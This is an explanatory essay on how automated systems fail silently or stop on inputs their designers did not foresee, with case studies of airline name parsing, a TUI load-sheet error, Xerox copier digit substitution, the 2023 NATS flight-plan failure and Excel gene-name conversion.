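# How automated systems fail on cases their designers did not foresee

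## What an edge-case failure is, shown by a booking system that misreads a name

An edge-case failure is an error that an automated system makes on an input its designers did not foresee. Every such system relies on assumptions about what people and other machines will send it, and it works on most days because those assumptions are usually good. When an input breaks one of them, the system may refuse the input, stop, or return a wrong answer that looks like all its other answers. For example, when a passenger called Amr books a flight, the airline's booking system issues the tickets in the name of Mr A.

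In 2019, Amr Eladawy wrote on a travel forum that when travel agents booked for him, airlines ended up with "A" as his first name. This had happened with several agents and airlines. The blog Points With Crew reprinted his question in *unusual name causes boarding pass drama*. When he booked on an airline's own website, the ticket read ELADAWY/AMRMR. On one booking, somebody swapped his first name and surname by mistake, and AMR appeared in full as the surname. The agents insisted that they had sent "Amr", but the airlines insisted that they had received "A".

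### How Amr becomes A

Travel agents reach airlines through a global distribution system (GDS), a reservation network such as Amadeus or Sabre, and many still type commands into a terminal window. A respondent on the forum traced the fault to one of these commands. To book John Smith in Amadeus, an agent types `NM1SMITH/JOHN MR`. NM opens a name entry, and 1 is the number of passengers with the surname that follows. A slash separates SMITH from JOHN, and a space separates JOHN from the title MR.

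Not all agents type a space before the title, according to the respondent quoted in inks' link-blog post *My name causes an issue with any booking* (2019). The software therefore also has to handle JOHNMR, presumably by checking whether the text after the slash ends in a known title. ELADAWY/AMR passes that check, so the software removes MR, records it as the title and keeps only A as the first name. The name stays intact if the agent types the title separately.

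| Agent types | First name stored | Title stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `NM1SMITH/JOHN MR` | JOHN | MR |
| `NM1ELADAWY/AMR` | A | MR |
| `NM1ELADAWY/AMR MR` | AMR | MR |

This explanation comes from a forum user, but industry documentation supports a good part of it. Amadeus' *PoweredPNR_AddMultiElements travellerInformation*, a reference page for programmers, has a single field for the first name and title. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, defines the field the same way for passenger data that airlines send to governments. In IATA's *PADIS EDIFACT Implementation Guide*, the passenger "Jones/John Mr" becomes JONES+JOHNMR, with no space before the title.

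Cathay Pacific's *Passenger name*, a table of name formats for travel agents, gives CHAN/UMR as the entry for a Mr Chan whose given name is the single letter U. By the same rule, ELADAWY/AMR is the correct entry for a Mr A. Eladawy, but it is also correct for a passenger with the given name Amr, entered without a title. No program could tell which is meant from the letters alone.

Travelport, another large GDS company, documents the clash in *Booking Traveler Name*. Its software reduces each name to two parts, the last name and a string that joins the first name, middle name, title and suffix without spaces. "Mr. John Jones" and "Johnmr Jones" therefore become identical, and the software does not accept both in one reservation. *Name field*, a Travelport help page for agents, prescribes a space before the title, but one of its sample entries lists a passenger as BMR, evidently a Mr B.

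None of these documents describes software that removes MR from the end of a name. The evidence for that step comes from travellers' reports. Three years before Eladawy's report, uni3052 (2016) wrote in *The mystery of the "M"*, a post on the frequent-flyer forum FlyerTalk, that Air Canada bookings made through a corporate travel desk changed William to Willia and a woman called Kim to "Mr. Ki". Other airlines on the same reservation kept the full name. In a reply, hoob (2016), who had written name-matching code for other airline systems, thought it quite possible that a rule for tidying up messy names had gone wrong. This makes the explanation likely, but doesn't establish which company's software removes the letters.

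Software that removes titles turns Amr into A, but leaving titles in place can also cause errors. Intelisys Aviation, which sells reservation software, receives names from distribution systems with the title attached, with the title after a space, or with no title. *No Fly (SATA - Secure Air Travel Act) Check for GDS Reservations*, its instructions for staff, explains that the software stores everything after the slash as the first name so that its records match those of the distribution system. Unless an agent deletes the title by hand, the software may then look for JOHNMR on a no-fly list that contains John, which would make the check invalid.

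### The terms that describe the failure

A *design assumption* is something the designers took to be true of every input, whether or not they wrote it down. In Eladawy's case, it would be that a first-name field ending in MR ends in a title. An *edge case* is an input or situation, usually rare, that the designers did not have in mind. Amr, however, is a very popular Arabic name, and was unusual only among the passengers the designers imagined.

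Engineers sometimes use "edge case" only for a single quantity at its limit, and *corner case* for several unusual conditions that occur together. By this definition, Eladawy's booking is a corner case because his name ends in the letters of a title and the agent left the title out. Neither condition does harm alone. In everyday software usage, "edge case" covers both.

A system is *brittle* if it works well on expected inputs but fails abruptly on inputs just outside them. The booking system reads JOHN MR and JOHNMR correctly, but it shortens AMR to A because it treats the last two letters as the title Mr. If the agent types AMR MR instead, the system reads the name correctly.

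If the explanation is right, somebody wrote the rule about MR, and an engineer could find it in the code. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. For example, a model trained to pick out names in text may make a similar mistake without containing any line of code about titles, so engineers can find its assumptions only by observing what it does.

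### Rejecting, crashing and storing a wrong record

A booking system could respond to ELADAWY/AMR in at least three ways. The first is to reject the entry. Travelport does this when a first or last name is all digits, so "traveler 4" and "9 Jones" both produce an error for invalid input. The agent sees the message, asks the passenger and types something else. This causes a delay, but the agent can fix the problem at the desk.

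The system could also crash. That is worse for the agent, and perhaps for everybody else using the system, but the system issues no ticket and somebody will call technical support. Engineers call a system *fail-stop* if it halts when it detects a problem instead of passing on a doubtful result. An accidental crash is roughly similar, since it also keeps the bad record from going further.

The booking system stored a wrong record for Eladawy and carried on. The first name "A" is a *plausible wrong output*, an incorrect result that has the form and range of a correct one, so nothing about it prompts a check. Airlines do carry passengers with one-letter given names, such as Cathay Pacific's Mr U Chan. A test for length or forbidden characters would pass the record. The airline receives what looks like a valid surname, first name and title, and issues the ticket and boarding pass from them. If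 the record does not include the letters the agent typed, nobody who handles it later has anything to compare it with. The disagreement between the agents and the airlines is consistent with this, because each side could be right about what its own screen showed.

This makes it a *silent failure*, one that raises no alarm a person could act on. Catching it requires a *test oracle*, the testers' term for a way to tell whether an output is correct. For a passenger's name the oracle is the passport, which the booking software doesn't have when it parses the name. The passenger must check the name against the passport, or the officer who inspects the boarding pass at the airport must do it. Eladawy ran into the problem during online check-in, well after the agent had finished.

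Travellers also learn to overlook oddly printed names on tickets. *Why is my name spelled different on the flight ticket*, a help page from the travel seller Sembo, tells customers that missing hyphens and a title joined to the name are "completely normal". This advice is right for nearly all of them, but it discourages a passenger called Amr from checking whether the system has misread the name.

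Travelport's documentation describes a substitution that would be even harder to notice. Some suppliers accept only certain titles, so the request sent to them may change "Doctor" to "Mr." while the travel agency's own data still show "Doctor". One airline, Jet2, also requires the traveller's gender, which the software derives from the title, and it maps uncertain titles to male. A woman who books as Doctor could therefore be recorded as a man in the request to Jet2. Misreading a title can have more serious consequences than annoyance. Software that took "Miss" to mean a child once put the wrong weight on the load sheet of a TUI airliner.

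### How many assumptions fit in a name field

The rule about MR is one of many assumptions programmers make about names. In 2010 Patrick McKenzie, a programmer working in Japan, published a list of 40 false ones, *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*. He wrote it after another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, complained that a computer system had rejected his surname for invalid characters. The list includes the assumptions that names use a single character set, fit in a fixed amount of space, and contain no numbers. A less obvious one is that two systems with data about the same person will hold the same name. The last is that people have names. McKenzie argues from experience and doesn't give a counterexample for every entry, but airline documentation contains several.

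Booking systems differ in how long a name they accept. Travelport's three reservation systems allow 54, 55 and 68 characters for the whole name, and individual airlines may accept fewer. Cathay Pacific has agents cut names off at 49 characters and put the full name in a separate remark. One system can therefore store a long name in full while the next cuts off the end.

Punctuation in names causes similar problems. Cybersource's *Special Characters*, a payment company's rules for airline data, bars apostrophes and hyphens, so Tom D'Angelo becomes Tom D Angelo and Susan Smith-Hawkins becomes Susan Smith Hawkins. Cathay Pacific also removes the hyphen but joins the two parts, so Sze-To becomes SZETO. A passenger with a hyphenated surname may therefore have different names in the payment record and the booking, even though everyone followed the instructions.

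Airline industry guidance includes special formats for one-letter surnames. Cathay Pacific gives agents two options for a Peter U: doubling the surname, as in UU/PETER MR, or joining it to the given name, as in UPETER/MR. IATA's *Passenger and Airport Data Interchange Standards EDIFACT Implementation Guide* (2011) also shows both methods, the first for a Miss Y and the second for a Miss A, and attributes both to the same industry rules. Under the guidance in American Airlines' *Passenger Name Field*, agents double certain letters in the booking because the Sabre system requires it, but keep the single letter in the data for the security check, so one reservation deliberately contains two versions of the traveller's surname.

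People with only one name are the best example of users adapting to fit a system. Booking formats expect a surname and a given name, so somebody has to make up the missing one. Qatar Airways' *Passengers with Single-Word Name* instructs agents to enter the name as a surname and put FNU in the other field, as in SMITH/FNU MR. Travelport expands FNU as "First Name Unavailable" and lists two other options, typing the same name twice or using the title alone as the given name. British Airways' *Name formats* uses the title in bookings and FNU in passport data. American Airlines does nearly the reverse, with MADONNA/FNU in its example booking and plain MADONNA in the security data. Air India's *CORRECT AND FULL NAME IN BOOKINGS* adds LNU, for a missing last name, on trips to or within Canada that include a flight operated by Air Canada.

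IATA has since changed its standard for messages between airlines from the title to FNU, which should reduce the variety. But a program that has no rule for FNU will treat those three letters as a real given name. The older practice may also help to explain Eladawy's trouble, because programmers have good reason to make software search the given-name field for titles if that field can contain just a title.

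### Whether a system should accept every name

McKenzie arguably asks for too much. No system will handle every possible name, and an airline needs only a name that matches the passport, not a record of how people refer to themselves. Strict checks also catch mistakes. A first name made up of digits is far more likely to be an error than a real name, and a form that accepts anything will store such errors along with the rare real names.

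The objection is a sound defence of rejecting some inputs. Graham-Cumming knew at once that the system had refused his name, and could complain. It is a weaker defence of what happened to Eladawy, because the software neither accepted nor refused his name. A system could keep its strict rules and still prompt the agent to confirm whether AMR is a name or an initial with a title. This would add a keystroke whenever an entry without a separate title ends in such letters. Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how often the case comes up, which travellers' anecdotes don't show.

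Changing the format is the more thorough remedy, but the industry has so far done it piecemeal. Travelport used to strip every space from names on their way to its Galileo system, and newer versions of its interface keep them. The programmer still has to add the space before the title by hand, and a name that is too long may still lose its middle space. American Airlines tells agents to leave titles out of the name field because they compromise the integrity of its data. If every agent and every program followed that rule, systems would not need to strip titles from names. Until then, an agent who follows it when booking for Amr Eladawy types ELADAWY/AMR, which is the entry that caused the lost letters, according to the forum answer.

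## What investigations of single failures found

Travellers' reports only suggest how Amr became A, but investigators traced a few other failures to the assumptions that caused them. Three of these failures involved an airliner's load sheet, a range of office copiers and the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control.

### A load sheet that counted women as children

Airlines estimate their passengers' total weight by adding up standard weights. The total goes onto a load sheet, which the pilots use to calculate take-off speeds and engine thrust. On 21 July 2020, a Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers and a load sheet that understated its take-off weight by 1,244 kg. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) traced the error to the check-in system, which had recorded 38 women with the title "Miss" as children, at 35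 kg each instead of 69 kg. The AAIB doesn't name the airline, but BBC News' *Software flaw led to 'serious incident' on Tui flight* (2021) identifies it as TUI.

The programmers had worked outside the UK, in a country the AAIB doesn't name, where Miss is the title for a child and Ms the title for an adult woman. The rule was presumably right for passengers there, but British women use Miss at any age. Like the rule that probably shortened Amr to A, this one depended on a few letters that could mean two things.

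Underestimating 38 passengers' weights by 34 kg each would produce an error of 1,292 kg, 48 kg more than the AAIB gives. The AAIB's text doesn't reconcile the two figures, but the difference is too small to affect the explanation.

At training meetings in London in February 2020, before the system went live, the airline's staff discussed the titles that different markets use, such as Mr, Mrs and Dr, but not how a title affected the standard weight. The airline also ran user acceptance tests, in which a customer's own staff try out new software. The system worked as expected, but none of the test scenarios dealt with titles. To see the problem, somebody had to know both that the software inferred age from the title and that British usage differed from the programmers', and evidently nobody made that connection.

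The error appeared on the first flight after the upgrade. On 10 July, a flight dispatcher and the airline's systems delivery manager noticed a woman listed as a child, and a check of the same flight found two more. Nobody filed a safety report, but the airline began correcting bookings by hand. Every afternoon and evening, staff changed Miss to Ms for adult women booked on the next day's flights. The airline also asked check-in staff to watch for women listed as children.

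On 17 July, the programmers added software to make the change automatically, but it could only correct bookings before check-in. The teams that corrected bookings by hand didn't work over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and online check-in for the Palma flight opened early on Monday, 24 hours before departure. Any woman who checked in as Miss before her booking was corrected was still counted as a child on the load sheet. A programmer was also modifying the automatic correction that Monday. This shouldn't have stopped it from working, but the AAIB could not rule that out. Three of the airline's aircraft took off on Tuesday with wrong load sheets.

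By then the airline had known about the problem with the title Miss for eleven days. Nobody had examined the assumption behind the original rule, but the workaround also had a weakness, because it depended on a person or a program getting to each booking before the passenger checked in.

The pilots had one more chance to catch the error. Their flight plan predicted a take-off weight of 66,495 kg and had 29 children on board, but the load sheet gave 64,889 kg and 65 children. The commander recalled thinking that the number of children was high but plausible, because passengers had been cancelling and changing trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the fleet. Baggage legitimately explained 225 kg of the weight difference, because ground staff had used actual weights for 150 bags, which averaged 14.5 kg instead of the standard 16 kg. After a brief discussion, the crew accepted the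 load sheet.

The crew compared the load sheet with an independent estimate and noticed that they disagreed. But the two documents often disagreed for harmless reasons, so this was weak evidence of a fault. The airline's rules required a new load sheet for any last-minute change of more than 500 kg, but that didn't help because nobody knew the weight was wrong.

The aircraft still had enough thrust because the crew had made a cautious assumption about the wind. The weather report gave the wind as calm, but it was light and variable, so the crew allowed for a tailwind of 5 knots, which would lengthen the take-off run. The table shows thrust as N1, the speed of the engine's fan as a percentage of a reference speed.

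| Take-off weight used | Wind assumed | Thrust (N1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load sheet, 1,244 kg too low | 5-knot tailwind | 88.3%, which the crew set |
| Actual weight | 5-knot tailwind | 88.9% |
| Actual weight | Calm | 88.2% |

The crew therefore set 0.6 percentage points less thrust than they would have with the right weight, and take-off speeds that were one knot too low. In the calm air that day, the aircraft needed 88.2% thrust, so the setting was 0.1 points above the requirement, and the AAIB concluded that the error hadn't compromised safety. That 0.1 was the remaining margin, though BBC News reported it as the size of the error. The crew's allowance for wind was not meant to cover a mistake about passengers, and a real tailwind of 5 knots would have used up the margin. This would not necessarily have caused an accident, since take-off requirements include other margins.

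American Airlines' system recorded a 101-year-old passenger, Patricia, as born in 2022 instead of 1922. According to The Independent's *American Airlines repeatedly mistakes 101-year-old woman for a baby*, BBC journalists witnessed the error before a flight from Chicago, and it had also happened the year before. On one trip she had to wait for a wheelchair because airport staff had not arranged one. Some part of the system probably keeps only the last two digits of the year and reads 22 as the most recent year that fits, but this is an inference, as the article includes no explanation from the airline. Patricia and her daughter had bought two adult seats, so comparing the fare with the recorded age might have exposed the error.

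### A copier that changed 6 into 8

In July 2013, David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, a combined scanner and copier, and printed the result. A small box in each room gave its area in square metres. In the copy, one room's area was about 22 square metres, and the much larger room next to it had an area of 14. Kriesel published pictures of the original and the copies in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. The wrong numbers were neatly printed and in the right places. One model made the same errors on every scan, while another made different ones on each of three runs.

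The fault lay in how the machine compressed the scanned picture. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, was not the cause, because Kriesel had switched it off and the machine should only have stored a picture.

The machines saved pages in an image format called JBIG2, which takes advantage of the repeated shapes on a page of text. The encoder cuts the page into small patches and groups the ones that look alike. It then stores one patch for each group, so a page with two hundred sixes may need only one picture of a 6. It also stores the positions where each patch belongs, and anyone who opens the file sees the stored patch at all of those positions.

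This works if every patch in a group shows the same character. But in small type, a 6 differs from an 8 by only a few dots on one side. If the test for similarity is too loose, the encoder puts a 6 into a group whose stored patch is an 8, and the file shows an 8 where the paper has a 6. JBIG2 also has a lossless method that prevents this by storing the difference between each original patch and its replacement, so the decoder can restore the original exactly. Kriesel concluded that Xerox's software left out this correction. He couldn't read the source code, but in his enlarged pictures the false eights have the small dent typical of the real ones, which supports his conclusion.

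Ordinary loss of quality blurs a digit, so a reader can see that it is uncertain and check the paper original. When the matching goes wrong, the method copies a different digit from elsewhere on the same page. The copy is sharp and in the right typeface and size, so the error tends to look plausible.

Readers could notice the errors only if they knew something about the numbers. On the construction plan, the drawing showed which room was larger. In a second document, a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. That error came to light several weeks after the scan, because the numbers in such tables usually rise from top to bottom and the 85 was out of order. The same table contained a 60 that had become an 80. Kriesel missed this second error while writing about the first, and learned of it from readers' emails after he had published the page.

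Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in 7-point type and scanned it. Many of the sixes came out as eights, next to sixes that were still correct. The page was well suited to producing errors, so the test demonstrates the fault but is weak evidence of how many digits changed in ordinary office documents.

Xerox took almost three weeks to establish what was wrong. The support staff Kriesel contacted on 25 July had never heard of the problem, although some of them reproduced it on their own machines. He wrote about it publicly on 1 August, and people around the world confirmed it. On 6 August, Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, told him that the company knew about substitutions in the "normal" compression setting. A manual of some 300 pages contained two warnings, and the administrator's menu displayed another, but only to someone changing the setting.

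Xerox advised customers to use the factory default, "higher", and stated on 7 August that they would see no substitutions with it. Two days later, Kriesel produced substitutions at that setting, using a finer resolution than the default required. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug could change numbers in every compression mode.

Xerox had foreseen substitutions in one mode and accepted them in return for smaller files, though probably few customers understood that a setting called "normal" involved this trade-off. A bug also caused the same substitutions in modes that Xerox believed were safe. Its staff had less reason to look for them there, and when a customer reported changed numbers, they could easily attribute the changes to the known limitation.

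The bug could last so long because the machine gave no error message. Many offices also scan documents so that they can stop using the paper, so nobody compares the scan with the original. Someone who did find a wrong number could easily blame the person who had typed it. According to reseller figures that Kriesel cites, hundreds of thousands of the machines were in use.

Xerox released the first software fixes on 22 August 2013, and the version Kriesel tested no longer matched patterns. Existing scans were not corrected. Where a file reuses an image patch, it contains no trace of the character on the paper, so no later software can recover it. Xerox also had no central list of customers, and nobody knew how many machines had received the fix. In March 2015, Germany's federal information security office banned JBIG2 for archiving.

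Kriesel warned that changed digits could lead to wrong invoices, bridge plans and doses of medicine. These worries are reasonable, but he doesn't document a case in which a changed digit hurt anybody, and the nature of the fault would make such a case hard to find.

### A flight plan with two places called DVL

Unlike the check-in system and the copiers, which kept running after making a mistake, software belonging to NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, stopped when it detected an impossible result on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday in England and Wales. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel to examine the failure, and the panel's findings are in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS also published its own investigation, with extracts from the flight plan.

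Airlines describe a planned route as a list of named positions, called waypoints, and the airways that connect them. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, receives the plan, adds more waypoints and sends both versions to the countries concerned. In the UK, a system called FPRSA-R works out which part of the route crosses British airspace and passes that part on for the controllers.

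The flight plan that caused the failure was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The airline's version included DVL, the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. For the last part of the journey, it gave an airway from GWC, a waypoint in southern England, to LGL in France, without listing the points in between. Eurocontrol's longer version listed those points, and one of them was Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL and is about 4,000 nautical miles from Devil's Lake.

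FPRSA-R first identified APSOV as the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, and found it in both versions. It then looked for the exit point. Airlines don't have to include one, so if the software couldn't find the expected point in the airline's version, it took the next point along the route from Eurocontrol's version and searched for that.

| Exit point tried | In the airline's version? | Result |
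| --- | --- | --- |
| SITET | No | Software tries the next point |
| ETRAT | No | Software tries the next point |
| DVL (Deauville) | Yes, but there it means Devil's Lake | Software accepts it |

The next point was LGL, which appeared in the airline's version and was in France, so checking it would have given the software a usable answer. Eurocontrol's version also included the expected times, 05:38 UTC over Devil's Lake and 12:36 over Deauville. These times were enough to tell the two places apart, but the software searched only for the letters.

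The result was a British section of the route that started at APSOV and ended in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass about six hours before APSOV. The software detected that this was impossible, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over and received the same flight plan. It had its own hardware, power supply and equipment room, but it ran the same software, so it reached the same result and stopped too. All of this took less than 20 seconds.

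The panel listed four conditions that a flight plan has to meet to cause this failure:

- The route includes two waypoints with the same code, both outside British airspace, one before the aircraft enters it and one after it leaves.
- One of them is close to the point where the aircraft leaves British airspace.
- The earlier waypoint is in the airline's version of the plan, and the later one is only in Eurocontrol's.
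- The exit point itself is missing from the airline's version.

NATS counts six, because it splits some of these in two. Duplicate codes alone are common. An estimated 3,000 or more waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The flight had also operated before, but its exact track varied from day to day. The system had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this combination, which engineers would call a corner case.

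The problem had been partly foreseen, however. NATS had given the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, a guide to extracting the British part of a route, which covered duplicate waypoints. The supplier acknowledged that its programmers had missed this logic. Not all of the guide's steps had become formal requirements. Both companies maintained that testing could not reasonably have found such a rare combination. The panel replied that NATS had specified how to handle duplicates, and that it would have expected both companies to check that the code did so. The panel's argument is stronger, because a tester working through the guide would only have needed to try a route with the same code at both ends, without guessing the four conditions.

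The software's failure at 08:32 was obvious, but the engineers took more than four hours to find the cause. The log entry didn't identify the flight plan responsible. The plan also stayed at the front of a queue in another system, which would remove it only after it had been processed successfully. Whenever the engineers restored the connection, that system sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again. A more specialised engineer, who was on call at home, reached the site at 11:47. NATS contacted the supplier at 12:39, and 19 minutes later the supplier told staff how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

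In the meantime, staff could type in about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 that the software handles at busy times. NATS therefore had to limit traffic, and the lowest limit was 30 flights an hour across its two centres. About 5,600 flights used British airspace that day, roughly 2,000 fewer than forecast. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75m to £100m, of which airlines bore about £65m. Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced aircraft and crew a week later. Neither investigation found any safety incident caused by the failure.

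### Whether the software should have stopped

In a statement a week after the failure, NATS (2023) argued that the system had no better option, because passing the plan on might have given controllers wrong safety-critical information and the effect of rejecting it was unknown.

The argument against passing on wrong data is strong. Controllers rely on flight data to know which aircraft are coming and where they are going, so a believable but wrong route might mislead them until the aircraft appeared somewhere else. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, but a collision would be far worse than a week of cancelled holidays. TUI's load sheet is not evidence that carrying on is safe, because the crew happened to have entered a tailwind that wasn't there.

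Stopping also has risks. Staff had to enter data by hand under pressure, and NATS told the panel that manual entry on a much larger scale would cause an unacceptable number of errors. Stopping was safe that day because of arrangements outside the software. NATS had about four hours of stored flight data and the power to hold aircraft on the ground. Without both, controllers would have faced a growing number of aircraft for which they had no data.

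The real dispute was about a third option, which was to set aside the one bad plan and continue with the rest. NATS and its supplier gave three reasons against it:

- The error kept the software from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue.
- The software could not know whether the problem affected one plan or many.
- Later messages about a flight change the earlier ones, so losing a message could corrupt the data that followed.

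The queue worked as it did because the programmers wrote it that way, and they could have written it differently. The worry that a fault might affect many plans is more serious. If the software's own table of waypoints were corrupt, for example, every result would be suspect, and stopping would be right. But the software could have tried the next few plans to see whether they failed too, which would suggest a fault in the system. If only one plan failed among hundreds of successes, that plan was more likely to be the problem. The software could also have preserved the order of messages by holding the failed plan, together with any later messages for the same flight, and alerting a member of staff.

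After lengthy discussions with NATS, the panel still thought that the design should have included something like a quarantine. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received data that had just stopped the main system. In its preliminary report, NATS had described removing the message as a better way to handle this error, but maintained that the system couldn't do so safely at the time.

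A test in the summer of 2024, after the panel had finished its report, settled much of the argument. A NATS engineer rebuilt the original 2018 version of the system in a simulator and gave it the flight plan from 28 August. It kept running because a separate check caught the nonsensical result and sent the plan to staff for manual handling, and the system went on to the next plan. Frequentis Comsoft had dropped the check in 2021 when it rewrote part of the software for a change in the structure of Scottish airspace. NATS had never known about the check, so it had no reason to test whether it was still there. More than 400,000 test plans, including some with other arrangements of duplicate waypoints, went through the new version without revealing the loss.

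The system could therefore have rejected the one flight plan, because the same product had once done so. Staff would also have had ample time to enter that plan manually, since it arrived four hours before the aircraft was due in British airspace and they could type in 60 plans an hour. The panel added the finding to its report to support its criticism. The finding doesn't prove that the 2018 version would have kept running after every unforeseen plan. The CAA has said that it will work with NATS to make sure the system keeps running after processing errors that nobody has specified.

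The other remedies that NATS costed were expensive. About 200 extra staff, working through the busiest seven months of the year, could replace 80% of the automatic capacity for £10.75m a year. Quarantining bad flight plans would not require these staff. The panel accepted that so large an expansion was not justified on grounds of either cost or safety. The cost of the 2023 failure, spread over the system's five years of service, is higher, at £15m to £20m a year, but one failure is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

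TUI's system could similarly have held back a single load sheet when the number of children was more than double the number expected, until somebody confirmed it. This would have delayed one flight and caused some false alarms in a summer when bookings changed constantly. After the incident, the airline introduced a manual check by its operations staff against the booked passenger loads, which serves the same purpose.

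The copiers' errors were harder to detect. NATS's software could detect that a route ending before it began was impossible, but 85 is as valid a number as 65. A copier doesn't interpret the figures on a page and can't check whether a column is in order, so Xerox could not have relied on the software to stop at an absurd result. It could have made the software compare each patch more strictly or store the differences, but the files would have been larger.

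### How the failures came to light

Case reports are good evidence of how a failure happened, especially when someone can reproduce it. Kriesel gave his readers a test page to scan on their own machines. NATS could run the same flight plan through different versions of its software. The AAIB's report has weaker evidence because it relied on the pilot's report form and information from the airline, but the cause it gives is simple and fits the pattern of women listed as children.

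Even a long investigation can get part of the mechanism wrong. Until June 2024, both NATS and the panel traced the shutdown to logic that had been missing since 2018. The logic had been missing since then, but for the first few years another check would have prevented the shutdown. NATS had relied on the supplier for the history of the code, and the panel had relied on NATS and the supplier. An engineer corrected the account after running the old software.

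These reports give little evidence of how often such failures occur. The figure of one stoppage in 15 million flight plans counts only plans that stopped the system, so it would leave out any for which the software chose a wrong but geographically possible exit point. There is no figure for how many digits the copiers changed. The AAIB mentions three women on 10 July and three flights on 21 July, but not how many passengers travelled with the wrong weight recorded on the days in between.

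The cases are also a skewed sample, because somebody had to notice each of them. A dispatcher saw that a passenger listed as a child was an adult, and Kriesel's plan happened to show a larger area for the smaller of two adjacent rooms. If the copier had changed 16 square metres to 18, the drawing would probably have looked fine. Errors of that kind don't lead to investigations, so estimating how common they are requires searching records that nobody has complained about.

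## How often silent errors occur in published data

Researchers can count the genetics papers that contain gene names mistakenly converted into dates. Geneticists often attach lists of genes to their papers as Excel files, and journals keep those files online, where anyone can search them. Software can recognise the converted names. Nobody can search old airline tickets in the same way for passengers whose first names lost two letters.

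### How a gene becomes a date

Every human gene has a short official name, called a symbol. The symbol for the gene septin 2 used to be SEPT2. Excel treats text of this form as a date, so when someone types or pastes SEPT2 into a cell, or opens a text file that contains it, Excel stores 2 September of the current year and displays 2-Sep.

Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so 2 September 2006 is 38962. If the user changes the cell's format to "number" or "text", the cell shows 38962, and saving the file makes that permanent. A reader may guess that 2-Sep was once SEPT2, but 38962 is much harder to recognise.

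Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues first described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), after two programs they were testing kept rejecting some gene names as unknown. Excel had turned at least 30 names into dates. It also misread laboratory identifiers such as 2310009E13 as numbers in scientific notation, although the E stands for a row on a plate of samples. More than 2,000 of the 60,770 identifiers in one Japanese collection had this form. One converted gene name had reached LocusLink, a carefully curated public database, from another public dataset.

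Many gene names that were converted to dates can be recovered because only one gene fits the date, although Zeeberg and colleagues called the conversions irreversible. Others can't be recovered from the date alone. Mar-01 can come from MARCH1 or MARC1, which have different functions, and 9/3/2010 comes from MARCH9 if the day is written first and SEPT3 if the month is. *Truke, a web tool* (Mallona and Peinado, 2017) describes software that restores a name when there is one candidate and otherwise marks the cell as ambiguous. Someone then has to identify the gene from other columns in the file, if they contain anything that helps.

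### Two screens of published papers

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 for gene names that Excel had converted to dates or scientific notation. Their software treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for conversions. They opened every flagged file and discarded ten false alarms. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained at least one converted name. The 987 affected files held 23,861 converted names, about 24 each, and 166 of the files had no other information that identified the original genes.

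The 19.6% is the share of papers with errors, and the share of gene names that were wrong is far lower. But many of the papers probably listed no gene that Excel would convert. If about 30 of 44,000 genes are vulnerable, a random list of 50 has only a 3% chance of including one. The error rate among papers that did list a vulnerable gene must therefore have been higher than 19.6%.

In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, again including Ziemann, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They took papers published from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and kept those with a word beginning "genom" in the title or abstract. Of these, 11,117 had gene lists in Excel files. The software flagged 3,470 papers. The team opened all 5,136 suspect files and ruled out 34 papers, leaving 3,436 with confirmed errors, or 30.9% of those with Excel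 gene lists.

The error rate was higher by half in the second screen, but differences between the two screens may explain much of the increase. The team wrote in The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research* (2021) that the problem was "actually getting worse". However, the second screen covered many more journals, and its software also recognised five-digit day numbers, which the first had missed. Day numbers accounted for 340 of 2,160 affected files that the team classified, or 15.7%. (Most are probably real conversions, because 86% correspond to dates in March or September.) Removing the same share of papers would lower the rate to about 26%, so the day numbers explain less than half of the gap. The different choice of journals may explain much of the rest.

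The yearly figures from the second screen are a better guide to the trend because the team obtained them all the same way.

| Year | Papers with Excel gene lists | Papers with errors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 936 | 282 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 490 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 471 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 440 | 31.2% |
| 2018 | 1,653 | 464 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 591 | 32.4% |
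| 2020 | 2,223 | 698 | 31.4% |

The first screen came out in August 2016 and attracted a lot of attention in the technology press and on social media. Abeysooriya and colleagues expected the rate to fall afterwards, but it didn't. Researchers who published in early 2017 may have prepared their files before they could have heard of the problem, but that hardly applies to papers from 2020. The team didn't measure the length of the gene lists, so publicity may still have helped some laboratories while longer lists raised the risk for others. Any benefit from the publicity was too small to show up in the total.

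Prestigious journals had higher error rates. Errors turned up in 39 of 74 papers in *Cell*, but in only 24 of 97 in *PLOS Computational Biology*. The team suspects that list length explains this pattern too.

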